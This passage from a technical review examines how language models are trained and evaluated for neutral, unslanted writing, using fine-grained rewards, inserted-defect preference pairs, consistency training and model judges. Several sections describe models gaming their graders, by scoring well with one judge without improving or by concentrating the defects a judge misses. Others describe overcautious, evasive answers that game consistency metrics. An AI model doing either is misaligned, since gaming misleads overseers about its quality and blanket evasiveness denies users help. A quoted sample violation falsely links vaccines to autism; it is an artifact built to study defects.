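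The first experiment trained GPT-2 to write less toxic continuations of short web texts that often lead models to write something offensive. Rewards came from a toxicity detector, which scored either the complete output or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The most toxic of four samples scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 after training on whole-text rewards and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. Because toxicity was the only category, this result supports rewarding individual sentences but doesn't test separate categories.

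In the second experiment, a T5 model answered ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages, and three reward models each scored one category of error. The first scored parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, the second each sentence for factual errors, and the third the whole answer for missing information. The first two gave +1 to a segment without such errors and −1 to a segment with them. To train the third, Wu and colleagues also turned error labels into preference pairs in which one answer left out less information than the other.

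For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward based on annotators' overall preferences:

| Training | Parts of sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 51.3% | 74.9% |
| Overall preference reward added | 48.2% | 78.1% |
| Separate rewards added | 51.3% | 81.6% |

These counts came from the same reward models used in training, which would bias the comparison towards separate rewards, but human annotators found a similar pattern in 200 test questions. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred those from separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and those from the overall reward in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The experiment changed both the categories and the points at which the model received rewards, so it can't show how much each contributed.

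Separate rewards still need weights. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average length of answers increased from 75 to 110. The share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of sentence parts without relevance errors fell from 64% to 43%. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. A style policy could have similar conflicts, for example if a reward for attribution leads a model to credit even settled facts to somebody.

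With separate rewards, developers can change the weights without collecting new labels. Error labels may also be easier to learn from. The reward model for missing information chose the right text in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preferences.

The annotation time depends on how the developer uses the labels. In this study, annotators took about six minutes per question either to label the errors in one output or to compare four outputs. Labelling one output per question was enough to train a segment-level reward model, but not to rank four outputs against one another. Labelling all four at the same speed would take about 24 minutes.

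Both experiments used models that are now very old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. None of the error categories concerned neutrality. For a style policy, a developer might use separate sentence-level rewards for editorialising and vague attribution, and a whole-text reward for missing viewpoints.

### Inserting defects on purpose

Ranking natural outputs works only if some are better than others. A developer can also take a good answer, insert a chosen defect and use the altered version as the worse text. For example, "The transport department reports that traffic fell by 12%" could become "Experts say that traffic fell by 12%". Because the developer chose the defect, the pair's error category is known without labeling.

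Such a pair also makes better use of the DPO loss by concentrating training on the defect and what follows it. A text's probability is a product over its successive words, and the two versions are identical up to the first change, so the factors for those words cancel when the loss compares the versions. However, the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two versions, so it can fall even if the good version becomes less likely, as long as the bad version's probability falls by a larger factor.

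Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, tested inserted errors on a larger scale. They began with UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they had the model they were about to train rewrite a good answer to add a factual or calculation error, a logical flaw or a hallucination. They then trained the model with KTO, which uses texts marked as good or bad and doesn't need matched pairs. They trained a comparison model on the same good answers, but with ordinary bad answers from the dataset.

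These are the average scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary bad answers | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

The averages hide some declines. Two of the seven scores measure truthfulness, and Llama gained 18.8 and 14.3 points on those. Its reasoning score fell from 68.5 to 62.9, and both mathematics scores also fell. Without the truthfulness scores, Llama's average would have dropped from 62.6 to 61.0.

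Inserting errors of any type helped more than choosing which types to insert. For Qwen2.5-7B, untargeted errors raised the average from 64.3 to 68.5, and an equal mixture of the three chosen types raised it to 70.2. Factual and calculation errors alone gave 68.3, slightly less than untargeted ones. The results also depended on which model inserted the errors. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 66.4 when a 1.5B model did the rewriting, compared with 71.0 for a 72B model.

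DPO benefited too, with an average of 64.8 for ordinary bad answers and 69.4 for inserted errors. Rao and colleagues suggest that ordinary pairs often contain two answers of similar quality, so the label "worse" means little. They inserted no style errors, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to something as subtle as editorialising.

Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026) also produced violations deliberately in *PAM*, but they asked models for complete answers instead of altering good ones. They wanted to train a moderation filter, a small model that checks another model's output. PAM's filter gives a separate compliance score for each of 17 rules, one of which requires neutrality and balance on controversial topics. A language model wrote instructions for obeying and breaking each rule, and other models followed them when answering the same questions. Three model judges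 then rated the answers from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance).

Fatehkia and colleagues did not use these answers as preference pairs, but another developer easily could, since each question has both compliant and noncompliant answers.

### When inserted defects don't resemble natural ones

To break the neutrality rule, PAM instructs the model to take sides, belittle minority opinions, use inflammatory language, promote products and recommend unethical actions, all at once. One sample question is whether parents should be more cautious about vaccines because many people link them to autism. The violating answer claims there is overwhelming evidence for the link, calls the experts puppets of the pharmaceutical industry and tells parents to rise up.

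A chatbot that usually breaks a neutrality policy with phrases like "much-needed" or "experts say" has little to learn from a preference pair if it was unlikely to write the rejected answer anyway. If that answer also makes a false medical claim, the model might learn to avoid such claims and learn nothing about neutrality.

Not all of PAM's violations are so extreme. The models that the researchers used to write violations gave answers with average compliance scores between 1.95 and 3.5, depending on the model and the rule. The researchers also balanced the training data to include mild and severe violations equally. When safety-trained models wrote the violations instead, the filter's average error rose from 0.73 to 0.80 points on a rule about cultural norms and from 0.99 to 1.11 on one about medical advice, but hardly changed on two other rules. Human annotators did not test the neutrality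 rule, so Fatehkia and colleagues don't show how well the method works for it.

SeaPO's results also suggest that training on extreme errors helps little. When Rao and colleagues varied the severity of untargeted errors, Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 66.4 with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate ones and 68.5 with major ones. With answers that were almost entirely wrong, it was 64.4, nearly the same as before training.

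Inserting a defect can also change the text in other ways. SeaPO's hallucinated answers were noticeably shorter than the originals, and the researchers think this may have harmed performance on complex reasoning. Similarly, if a developer created false balance by adding a paragraph for a fringe view, the worse text would always be longer, and the model could learn to write short answers. If a different model writes the bad versions, its vocabulary and punctuation may also reveal which version is bad.

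Inserted defects can also appear in unnatural places. A model asked to add editorialising may put "shockingly" at the start of a sentence, while chatbots more often add a comment about significance at the end. Slant from the choice of facts is even harder to insert, because the rewriter has to know which facts matter.

Developers can check for some of these problems before training. They can compare the two versions' lengths, have annotators label both with the ordinary codebook, and reject a pair if the bad version lacks the intended defect or contains others. *XQ-MEval* (2026) uses a similar check, in which native speakers filter the errors that a model has inserted into good translations. Developers can also mix altered texts with natural ones and ask annotators to tell them apart. If they usually can, the model can probably learn the same clues.

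## Does training on such labels improve the text?

Wu and colleagues found that separate rewards improved a model's answers, but none of the rewards concerned neutrality. More recent studies have trained models for political balance, neutrality, writing quality and adherence to a religious framework, and most report better text. But even the studies that began with detailed categories or edits reduced them to one or two scores before training.

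### A taxonomy of political bias

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies covert political bias, defined as unequal treatment of comparable left-wing and right-wing subjects by a model that doesn't openly take a side. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable to a reader who hasn't seen the other.

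Their taxonomy has 38 techniques in seven categories:

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Presenting a group's most extreme members as typical |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Writing "death tax" for "inheritance tax" |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing that one side "stated" and the other "claimed" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "Mistakes were made" to avoid naming who made them |
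| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Writing "experts agree" without naming any |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to an opponent's similar fault |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding stronger evidence from one side |

Some of these techniques, including vague attribution, false balance and loaded terms, also appear in Wikipedia's policy. Each definition also includes which side the technique favours. The taxonomy covers only covert bias, so it leaves out open advocacy.

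### How Political Consistency Training works

Phan and colleagues call their method Political Consistency Training (PCT). They took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model select about 500 with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics. From these they made two kinds of prompts, 500 of each.

The first kind of prompt is a request for one side of an issue, such as "Tell me how good gun control is". A model judge scores the answer from 0 to 5 for helpfulness and gives low scores to refusals and heavy hedging.

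Prompts of the second kind are open, such as "Tell me about gun control". For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro has already written two answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge places the new answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing answer) to 5 (like the right-wing one), using the taxonomy as a guide. It also scores the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward multiplies the two results:

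Reward = B × H

B is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a slight slant and 1 for a strong slant. H is 3 for a helpful answer, 1 for an answer that does not take a position and 0 for a broken one.

A balanced, helpful answer therefore earns 12, a balanced but evasive one earns 4, and a broken one earns nothing, however balanced it seems. If the reward added B and H, a balanced but broken answer would earn 4, the same as a helpful answer with a strong slant. Choosing the values of B and H is also a policy decision, because they rank a helpful answer with a slight slant, which earns 6, above a balanced but evasive one.

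### Why one measure is not enough

The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, with five wordings of each request, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge reads both answers in a pair and scores how differently they treat their subjects. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge scores each answer separately. Both scores are converted to percentages, and higher is better.

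A model can score well on Sentiment Consistency by being equally cautious about everything. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, scored 48.6% on Sentiment Consistency, higher than any of the newer commercial models in the comparison, but only 24.4% on Helpfulness Consistency. Instructions can have a similar effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the guidance on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its chat service, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

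A model can also score well on Helpfulness Consistency by adopting whatever view the prompt suggests. Phan and colleagues expect Sentiment Consistency to detect this, because each answer would be slanted. But the judge checks for differences between the two answers, so a model that argued equally strongly for both sides could score well on both measures. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment on "Argue that..." prompts.

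Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of the answers. A model that helped with every left-wing prompt and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that was partly helpful every time.

### What the training changed

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and compared it with much larger commercial ones:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
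|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 was the judge for these results. Using a different judge matters because a model can learn to score well with one judge without otherwise improving. Phan and colleagues also rescored the answers with three more judges, including Gemini. Across all four judges, Sentiment Consistency was between 17% and 23% before training and between 45% and 62% after it. However, all the judges used the same taxonomy, so changing the judge wouldn't reveal a fault in it.

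The trained model's lead over the commercial models is less certain than its improvement over the original Qwen. One of the five test wordings, "Tell me how good X is", is also a training prompt, and another only adds "Don't hold back!" to it. On those two, the trained model beat the best commercial model on Sentiment Consistency by 18 and 27 points. But Grok 4.1 Fast did better when the prompt asked for a paragraph (70.0% against 64.8%) or an argument (71.0% against 60.5%). Training raised Qwen's score by more than 30 points on every wording. It also raised Qwen's score from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts.

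These scores combine all 38 techniques, so they can't show whether the trained model used fewer vague attributions or loaded verbs. Symmetry is also a weaker requirement than neutrality, because a model that editorialises in favour of both Obama and Reagan may be consistent. The helpfulness judge in the test gives credit for emotional appeals and a passionate tone. That makes sense if the user has asked for an argument, but a developer who wants encyclopedic answers would have to rewrite the judge's instructions or risk encouraging advocacy.

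### Training on one neutrality score

Google researchers took a simpler approach and trained without error categories. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHQ-NPOV, a dataset of 300 questions and answers on 89 controversial topics. Four writers wrote the answers, making some deliberately one-sided. Three to five annotators then scored each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5, using a definition adapted from Wikipedia's. The 172 answers that averaged 3 or more counted as neutral.

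The model was Google's PaLM 2, from 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues first trained it to imitate the 132 best answers. They then trained a reward model on all 300 scores and used it for reinforcement learning. They tested the result on 1,190 new questions, about a quarter of them on topics absent from the training data. Gemini 1.5 classified each answer as neutral or not.

Other automatic raters checked for two features. Supportive details are facts, examples or statistics that back up the arguments, and oversimplification is the loss of important complexity. Averaged over all the questions, the results were as follows, with each row adding a step to the one above:

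| Version of the model | Neutral | Has supportive details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 40.5% | 56.0% | 34.2% |
| With an instruction to be neutral | 80.3% | 35.3% | 57.9% |
| After imitating 132 good answers | 97.1% | 60.2% | 31.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 85.2% | 8.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised neutrality by only two points, partly because most answers were already neutral, but it removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures. The neutrality rate also doesn't reflect every improvement, since an answer that goes from 3 to 5 counts as neutral both times. The reward model had learned from the full scale, on which answers scoring 4 or more had to be well written as well as neutral. The model being trained could therefore keep increasing its reward by improving answers that already counted as neutral.

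Those two features improved because of how the researchers had chosen them. Of the seven features their linguists had listed as relevant to neutrality, these two separated barely neutral answers from very good ones. Training that rewards high-scoring answers should also reward whatever usually goes with a high score, so an overall score can change features that nobody labelled for training, as long as they affect the score. The comparison of training methods doesn't cover the other five features, including framing bias and subjective language, which are closer to editorialising.

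Vague attribution shows the limits of relying on one score. An answer about the drinking age that scored 4 out of 5 includes the sentence "On one side, people think the drinking age should be lowered." An annotator following the codebook would label "people think" as vague attribution unless a reference identified the people. After reinforcement learning, the model's answer on gerrymandering still contained "some people arguing". If the annotators saw nothing wrong with such phrases, there was no reason to expect training on their scores to remove them.

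The instruction to be neutral doubled the share of neutral answers but made them less detailed and more simplified. The examples were also important. When the researchers skipped training the model to imitate them and went straight to reinforcement learning, only about 84% of answers were neutral. Generating ten answers with the untrained model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest did slightly better, at 87%.

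All these results depend on automatic raters. The neutrality rater agreed with the human pass-or-fail labels on 95% of the 300 dataset answers, but people wrote most of those answers, and many were blatantly one-sided. The rater may be less accurate on a trained model's output, where the remaining faults are subtler. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the trained model still made things up, so some of the added details may be false.

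### Rewards learned from expert edits

Professional writers' corrections are another source of training data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used LAMP, a collection of AI-written paragraphs that writers had edited, assigning each edit to one of seven categories. The study used 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph. Its reward model learned to predict the scores and to recognise the edited version, but was not trained on the seven categories.

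They tested the reward model on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. It chose the better text 74% of the time on average, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3 and 41% for GPT-4o. That average somewhat overstates how well it judges quality, because it was almost perfect on a dataset that compared human writing with AI writing. Even Pangram, a tool that only detects AI text, averaged 65%. On comparisons by ordinary chatbot users, the reward model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

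The researchers then used the reward model to choose between edits. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the LAMP edits to find and rewrite faulty spans in drafts. For each of 100 drafts, the editing model produced 20 revisions, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. Without error labels, nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision.

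The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one. Editing alone therefore helped only a little, and most of the gain came from choosing the revision with the highest score. The writers agreed with the reward model's ranking in 66% of comparisons. Agreement was 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point, but when the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time.

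This experiment used the reward to select finished text, so it can't show what would happen if a model trained against the reward for thousands of steps. Later researchers have trained writing models with other rewards, and much of their work concerns the form of the reward. *Writing-RL* (2025) reports better results when a judge compares each output with a reference text than when it scores the output on its own. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a comparison-based reward did better than a score-based reward on the researchers' own test set (3.93 against 3.69), but slightly worse on a public benchmark (8.68 against 8.77). *R2-Write* (2026) also rewards a model for noticing and fixing problems as it works, but only if the final text earns a positive reward. PCT's multiplication similarly stops a model from earning a reward for balance with a useless answer.

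### Do preference pairs add anything to good examples?

Hoffmann and colleagues found that imitation produced much of the improvement. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, September 2026) tested this more directly. It introduced the NADA datasets, created to train models to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The framework covers more than style, but parts of it resemble a style policy, such as the requirements that answers distinguish scholarly consensus from disagreement, give relevant context and avoid inflammatory language.

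Over about a year, seven experts looked for questions that language models answered badly. They marked each model's answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, without error categories, and wrote or approved a better one. This produced about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The researchers added these to the training set for a small Gemma model, where they made up about 0.1% of the examples and under 3% of the pairs.

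They trained three versions of the model. The baseline had none of the new data, the second had the new examples, and the third had the examples and the preference pairs, which it learned from through DPO. Three senior experts then compared the answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
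| Baseline against examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against examples and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Examples against examples and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The examples clearly helped. The preference pairs may have helped a little more, but the difference between 28.0% and 20.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). For some questions, the added pairs seem to have made the answers worse.

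The overlap between the two datasets may explain the small effect. In 91% of the pairs, an expert had written or edited the preferred answer, and the pairs came from questions already in the example set. The model had therefore probably learned from most of the preferred answers before it was trained on the pairs. Many of the rejected answers came from other models, so they may have contained mistakes that this model rarely made. A different set of pairs could have had a larger effect, especially if both answers came from the model being trained.

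Even the clear result requires some caution, because the experts tended to prefer longer answers. Answers from the model with the new examples averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline. Under the framework, answers should include context, so some of the extra length was intentional, but Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of better content. Length can't explain the result of the comparison between the two trained models, whose answers were almost equally long.

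The three experts also disagreed a lot about individual answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.18 for the first comparison and 0.04 for the last, barely better than chance. With so much disagreement and only 150 questions, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the pairs. The same experts had led the work on the framework and the data, so they were well qualified to apply the framework but not independent of it.

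### Category labels against overall judgements

None of these results shows that training a model with a detailed taxonomy works better than training it with an overall judgement. PCT used a taxonomy, but Phan and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one and with commercial models, none of which had been trained on overall judgements of the same answers. SHQ-NPOV worked well with a single score, but a taxonomy might have worked better or produced the same improvement with fewer examples.

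Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, come closer to a comparison. They take a writing request with several requirements for content, style, format and length. The preferred text answers the full request. For the rejected text, they remove some of the requirements before the model writes, so the result will probably fail to meet them. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to judge how well a text meets specific requirements.

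Ren and colleagues tested their reward model on sets of five answers, each missing more requirements than the last. Its rankings scored 94.6, where 100 means the intended order, compared with 75.4 and 82.5 for two general-purpose reward models. They then used it to train several writing models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100 on a writing benchmark, while the newer Qwen3-8B rose only from 74.9 to 76.2. They report that their method beat the other training strategies and reward models they tried.

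This suggests that detailed training data can help, but a missing requirement is different from a defect such as editorialising. A request for a formal tone doesn't tell the writer how to treat a disputed claim. The ranking test also favoured the new reward model, because the researchers built the test answers the same way as its training data. The general-purpose reward models were trained on other data, so the level of detail alone may not explain the gap.

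Few studies have compared category-based rankings with overall rankings of the same texts. The Fine-Grained RLHF experiment made a similar comparison, but it also changed the timing of the rewards. A cleaner experiment would begin with several outputs for each of a few thousand prompts. One group of annotators would label the defects, and another would choose the better text overall. The researchers would make the same number of preference pairs from each group's judgements and train a separate copy of one model on each set, with all other settings equal. New annotators would then count the defects in both models' outputs, and other readers who had never seen the taxonomy would choose the outputs they preferred.

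The experiment should also include a third copy, trained on as many overall judgements as the budget for error labels could buy. Error labels are more expensive, so they might produce a better model than overall judgements do from the same number of pairs, but a worse one for the same money.

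## How do the labels measure the failures that remain?

After training, a developer needs to know which defects the model still produces and how often. An error profile shows how common each error category is in a sample of the model's output. The developer can compare the profile with an earlier model's, or use it to decide what to fix first.

### What to sample and what to count

How often a defect appears depends on the prompts. A chatbot may almost never sound like an advocate in ordinary use but often do so when someone asks an angry political question. A developer can estimate how often users meet each defect from a random sample of real requests. If political questions are too rare in that sample to study, the developer can add more and give them less weight in the overall estimate. To compare the model before and after training, the developer should give both versions the same prompts,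 none of them from the training data.

The developer must also choose whether to measure the share of texts with at least one defect, the share of sentences with one, or the number of defects per 1,000 words. A longer text has more chances to contain a defect, so counting by text penalizes models that write longer texts.

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, counted false claims in two ways. NewsBench is a test of news answers from Forum AI, the company that developed the flowchart for political neutrality. Four models with web search answered 3,135 prompts, and a model judge checked each factual claim:

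| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Average share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Grok did worst when failures were counted per answer, and Claude did worst when they were counted per claim. Gemini did much better than Grok per answer but only slightly better per claim, partly because it made fewer claims. In a style profile, it makes sense to count loaded terms per sentence or per 1,000 words, but a missing viewpoint can only be counted per text.

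Each rate needs a confidence interval. If 48 of 400 answers contain a defect, the prevalence is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 16%. If 28 of 400 contain it after training, the prevalence is 7%, with an interval of about 5% to 10%. The five-point fall is unlikely to be chance, even though these intervals overlap slightly, because the interval for the difference runs from about one point to nine. Even if none of the 400 answers contains the defect, the true rate could be close to 1%.

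Confidence intervals for sentence rates need more care because an answer that editorialises once will often do so again. This means 4,000 sentences from 400 answers contain less information than 4,000 unrelated sentences. A common solution is to resample whole answers many times and measure how much the sentence rate varies.

### Why the total is not enough

Suppose annotators label 500 answers from a model before training and 500 after it. This invented table gives the number of answers that contain each defect:

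| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional wording | 90 | 30 |
| Editorialising | 60 | 35 |
| Vague attribution | 25 | 45 |
| Advocacy-like language | 15 | 10 |
| False balance | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 140 |

The total number of errors fell by 30%, but vague attribution nearly doubled. The model may have learned to write "critics consider the plan reckless" where it used to call the plan reckless itself. False balance also doubled, but there were so few cases that the increase could be due to chance. If none of ten independent categories has really changed, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change significantly, so a surprising rise is worth checking on new prompts.

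In the SHQ-NPOV experiments, an instruction to be neutral similarly left more of the answers oversimplified.

The total also ignores severity. Suppose all 200 labels before training were minor and 20 of the 140 after training were major. If major defects have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1, the weighted total rises from 200 to 220 even though the number of labels fell. A profile should therefore report major and minor rates separately, with any weighted total as an extra.

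One answer can have several defects, so the 140 labels might come from as few as 45 answers or as many as 140. Developers can measure this overlap by counting how often each pair of categories occurs in the same answer. If false balance mostly appears alongside vague attribution, both may have the same cause, such as the model writing "experts are divided" without checking whether they are.

Pooling the categories can also produce a high failure rate that is hard to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the answers failed only on bias or choice of sources.

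### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge misses some defects and flags some clean texts, so the share of texts it flags can differ from the true prevalence of defects. For each category, the judge's sensitivity is the share of defective texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean texts that it passes. Developers can estimate both by having careful annotators label some of the same texts, including texts that the judge passed.

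Let p be the true prevalence. The flagged texts consist of defective texts that the judge caught and clean texts that it flagged by mistake:

Observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

Observed rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

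True prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 12% of answers before training and 7% after it. The corrected rates are 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%, and 0.02 / 0.75, or about 2.7%. In 1,000 answers, this means:

| | Defective answers | Defective and flagged | Clean but flagged | Total flagged |
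|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93 | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| After training | 27 | 21 | 49 | 70 |

The observed rate fell by about 40% and the true rate by about 70%. After training, a developer who reads the flagged answers to find out what is still wrong will mostly find false alarms.

When a defect is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the developer estimated 0.95 from only 200 clean answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.97. At 0.97, the prevalence after training would be 5.2% rather than 2.7%, and at 0.91 the formula gives a negative number, because false alarms alone would exceed the observed 7%. The size of the improvement is more certain, because subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the specificity in the numerator. The fall is between 6.5 and 7.0 points across that range.

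### When the judge errs differently on two models

This comparison assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' text. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, provide some evidence against that assumption. Three systems rewrote biased sentences from Wikipedia, and a model judge decided whether each rewrite had fixed the problem. Two students then judged 40 sentences from each system without knowing which system had written them:

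| Guidance the system received | Fixed, according to the judge | Fixed, according to the students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules in the NPOV policy | 55.0% | 85.0% | 30.0 points |
| The 20 policy passages most similar to the sentence | 47.5% | 65.0% | 17.5 points |
| Only the rules that applied to the sentence | 70.0% | 92.4% | 22.4 points |

The students and the judge ranked the systems in the same order, but by different margins. The judge put the all-rules system 7.5 points ahead of the one with similar passages, and the students put it 20 points ahead. With only 40 sentences, some of this difference could be chance, and the students may have been too lenient.

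Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders of even-handedness. Their results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. The paper links this to GPT-5 sometimes rating a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A judge that misses this failure will make more mistakes on a model that often produces it.

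Training a model against the judge makes the judge's error rates more likely to differ between text from before and after training. Training rewards any text the judge passes, including text whose defects it misses, so those defects can become a larger share of the defects that remain. If sensitivity on the new model's text fell from 0.80 to 0.40, an observed rate of 7% would mean a true prevalence of 5.7%. The model might also learn to avoid harmless words that the judge used to flag by mistake. If that raised specificity to 0.98, the same observed rate would mean a true prevalence of 13%, higher than the 9.3% before training.

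The developer can avoid the assumption by having annotators check the trained model's text. They label random samples of the flagged and unflagged answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 7% of answers, and 30% of the flagged answers and 0.5% of the unflagged ones are defective, the true prevalence is 0.07 × 0.30 + 0.93 × 0.005, or about 2.6%. This takes a lot of labelling because defects are rare among unflagged answers. If annotators find two in a sample of 400, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. A second model judge costs less than annotators, but it may miss the same defects as the first.

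### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced a test with about 500 prompts. There are five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one prompt asks what role the border plays in security and the economy, and another claims that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers on five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

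| Axis | What the grader looks for | How common OpenAI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | The model presents political opinions as its own | Among the most common |
| Asymmetric coverage | The answer favours one legitimate view or omits others, although the user didn't ask for one side | Among the most common |
| User escalation | The answer repeats and amplifies the user's political stance | Among the most common |
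| User invalidation | The answer dismisses the user's view on political grounds, for instance with scare quotes | Rare |
| Political refusals | The model declines a political request without a valid reason | Rare |

Personal political expression is close to editorialising, and asymmetric coverage is close to a failure of due weight. No axis specifically covers vague attribution, so a model that credits every opinion to unnamed critics could still score well on personal political expression.

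Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged prompts, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias. An average of 0.1 could mean slight bias in every answer or severe bias in one answer out of ten, so the scores don't measure how common bias is. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard, did not score zero, so part of every score may reflect the grader's strictness.

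OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most answers in the sample had nothing to do with politics. If 1% were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. The estimate doesn't measure how much bias the grader missed, but it does show that the grader raised very few false alarms on ordinary traffic, since even a specificity of 99.9% would have produced ten times as many flags.

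A *Washington Post* test of a later model gave a very different impression. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* adds that the models had to answer in 30 words and that a reporter scored the answers. Thirty words leave little room for a second view, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 questions, which would put the confidence interval for the 80% at roughly 63% to 90%. The 80% doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because the *Post* chose questions on disputed issues, while nearly all of OpenAI's production sample covered other topics.

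OpenAI still uses the evaluation to test whether its models stay objective, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which gives no newer scores for the five axes.

### NewsBench by category

NewsBench also covers neutrality and the quality of cited sources. These results are from May 2026:

| Model | Answers that failed neutrality | Source quality (0–100) | Lean of the failures |
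|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 78.8 | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.8% | 81.5 | 12.7 left for each right |
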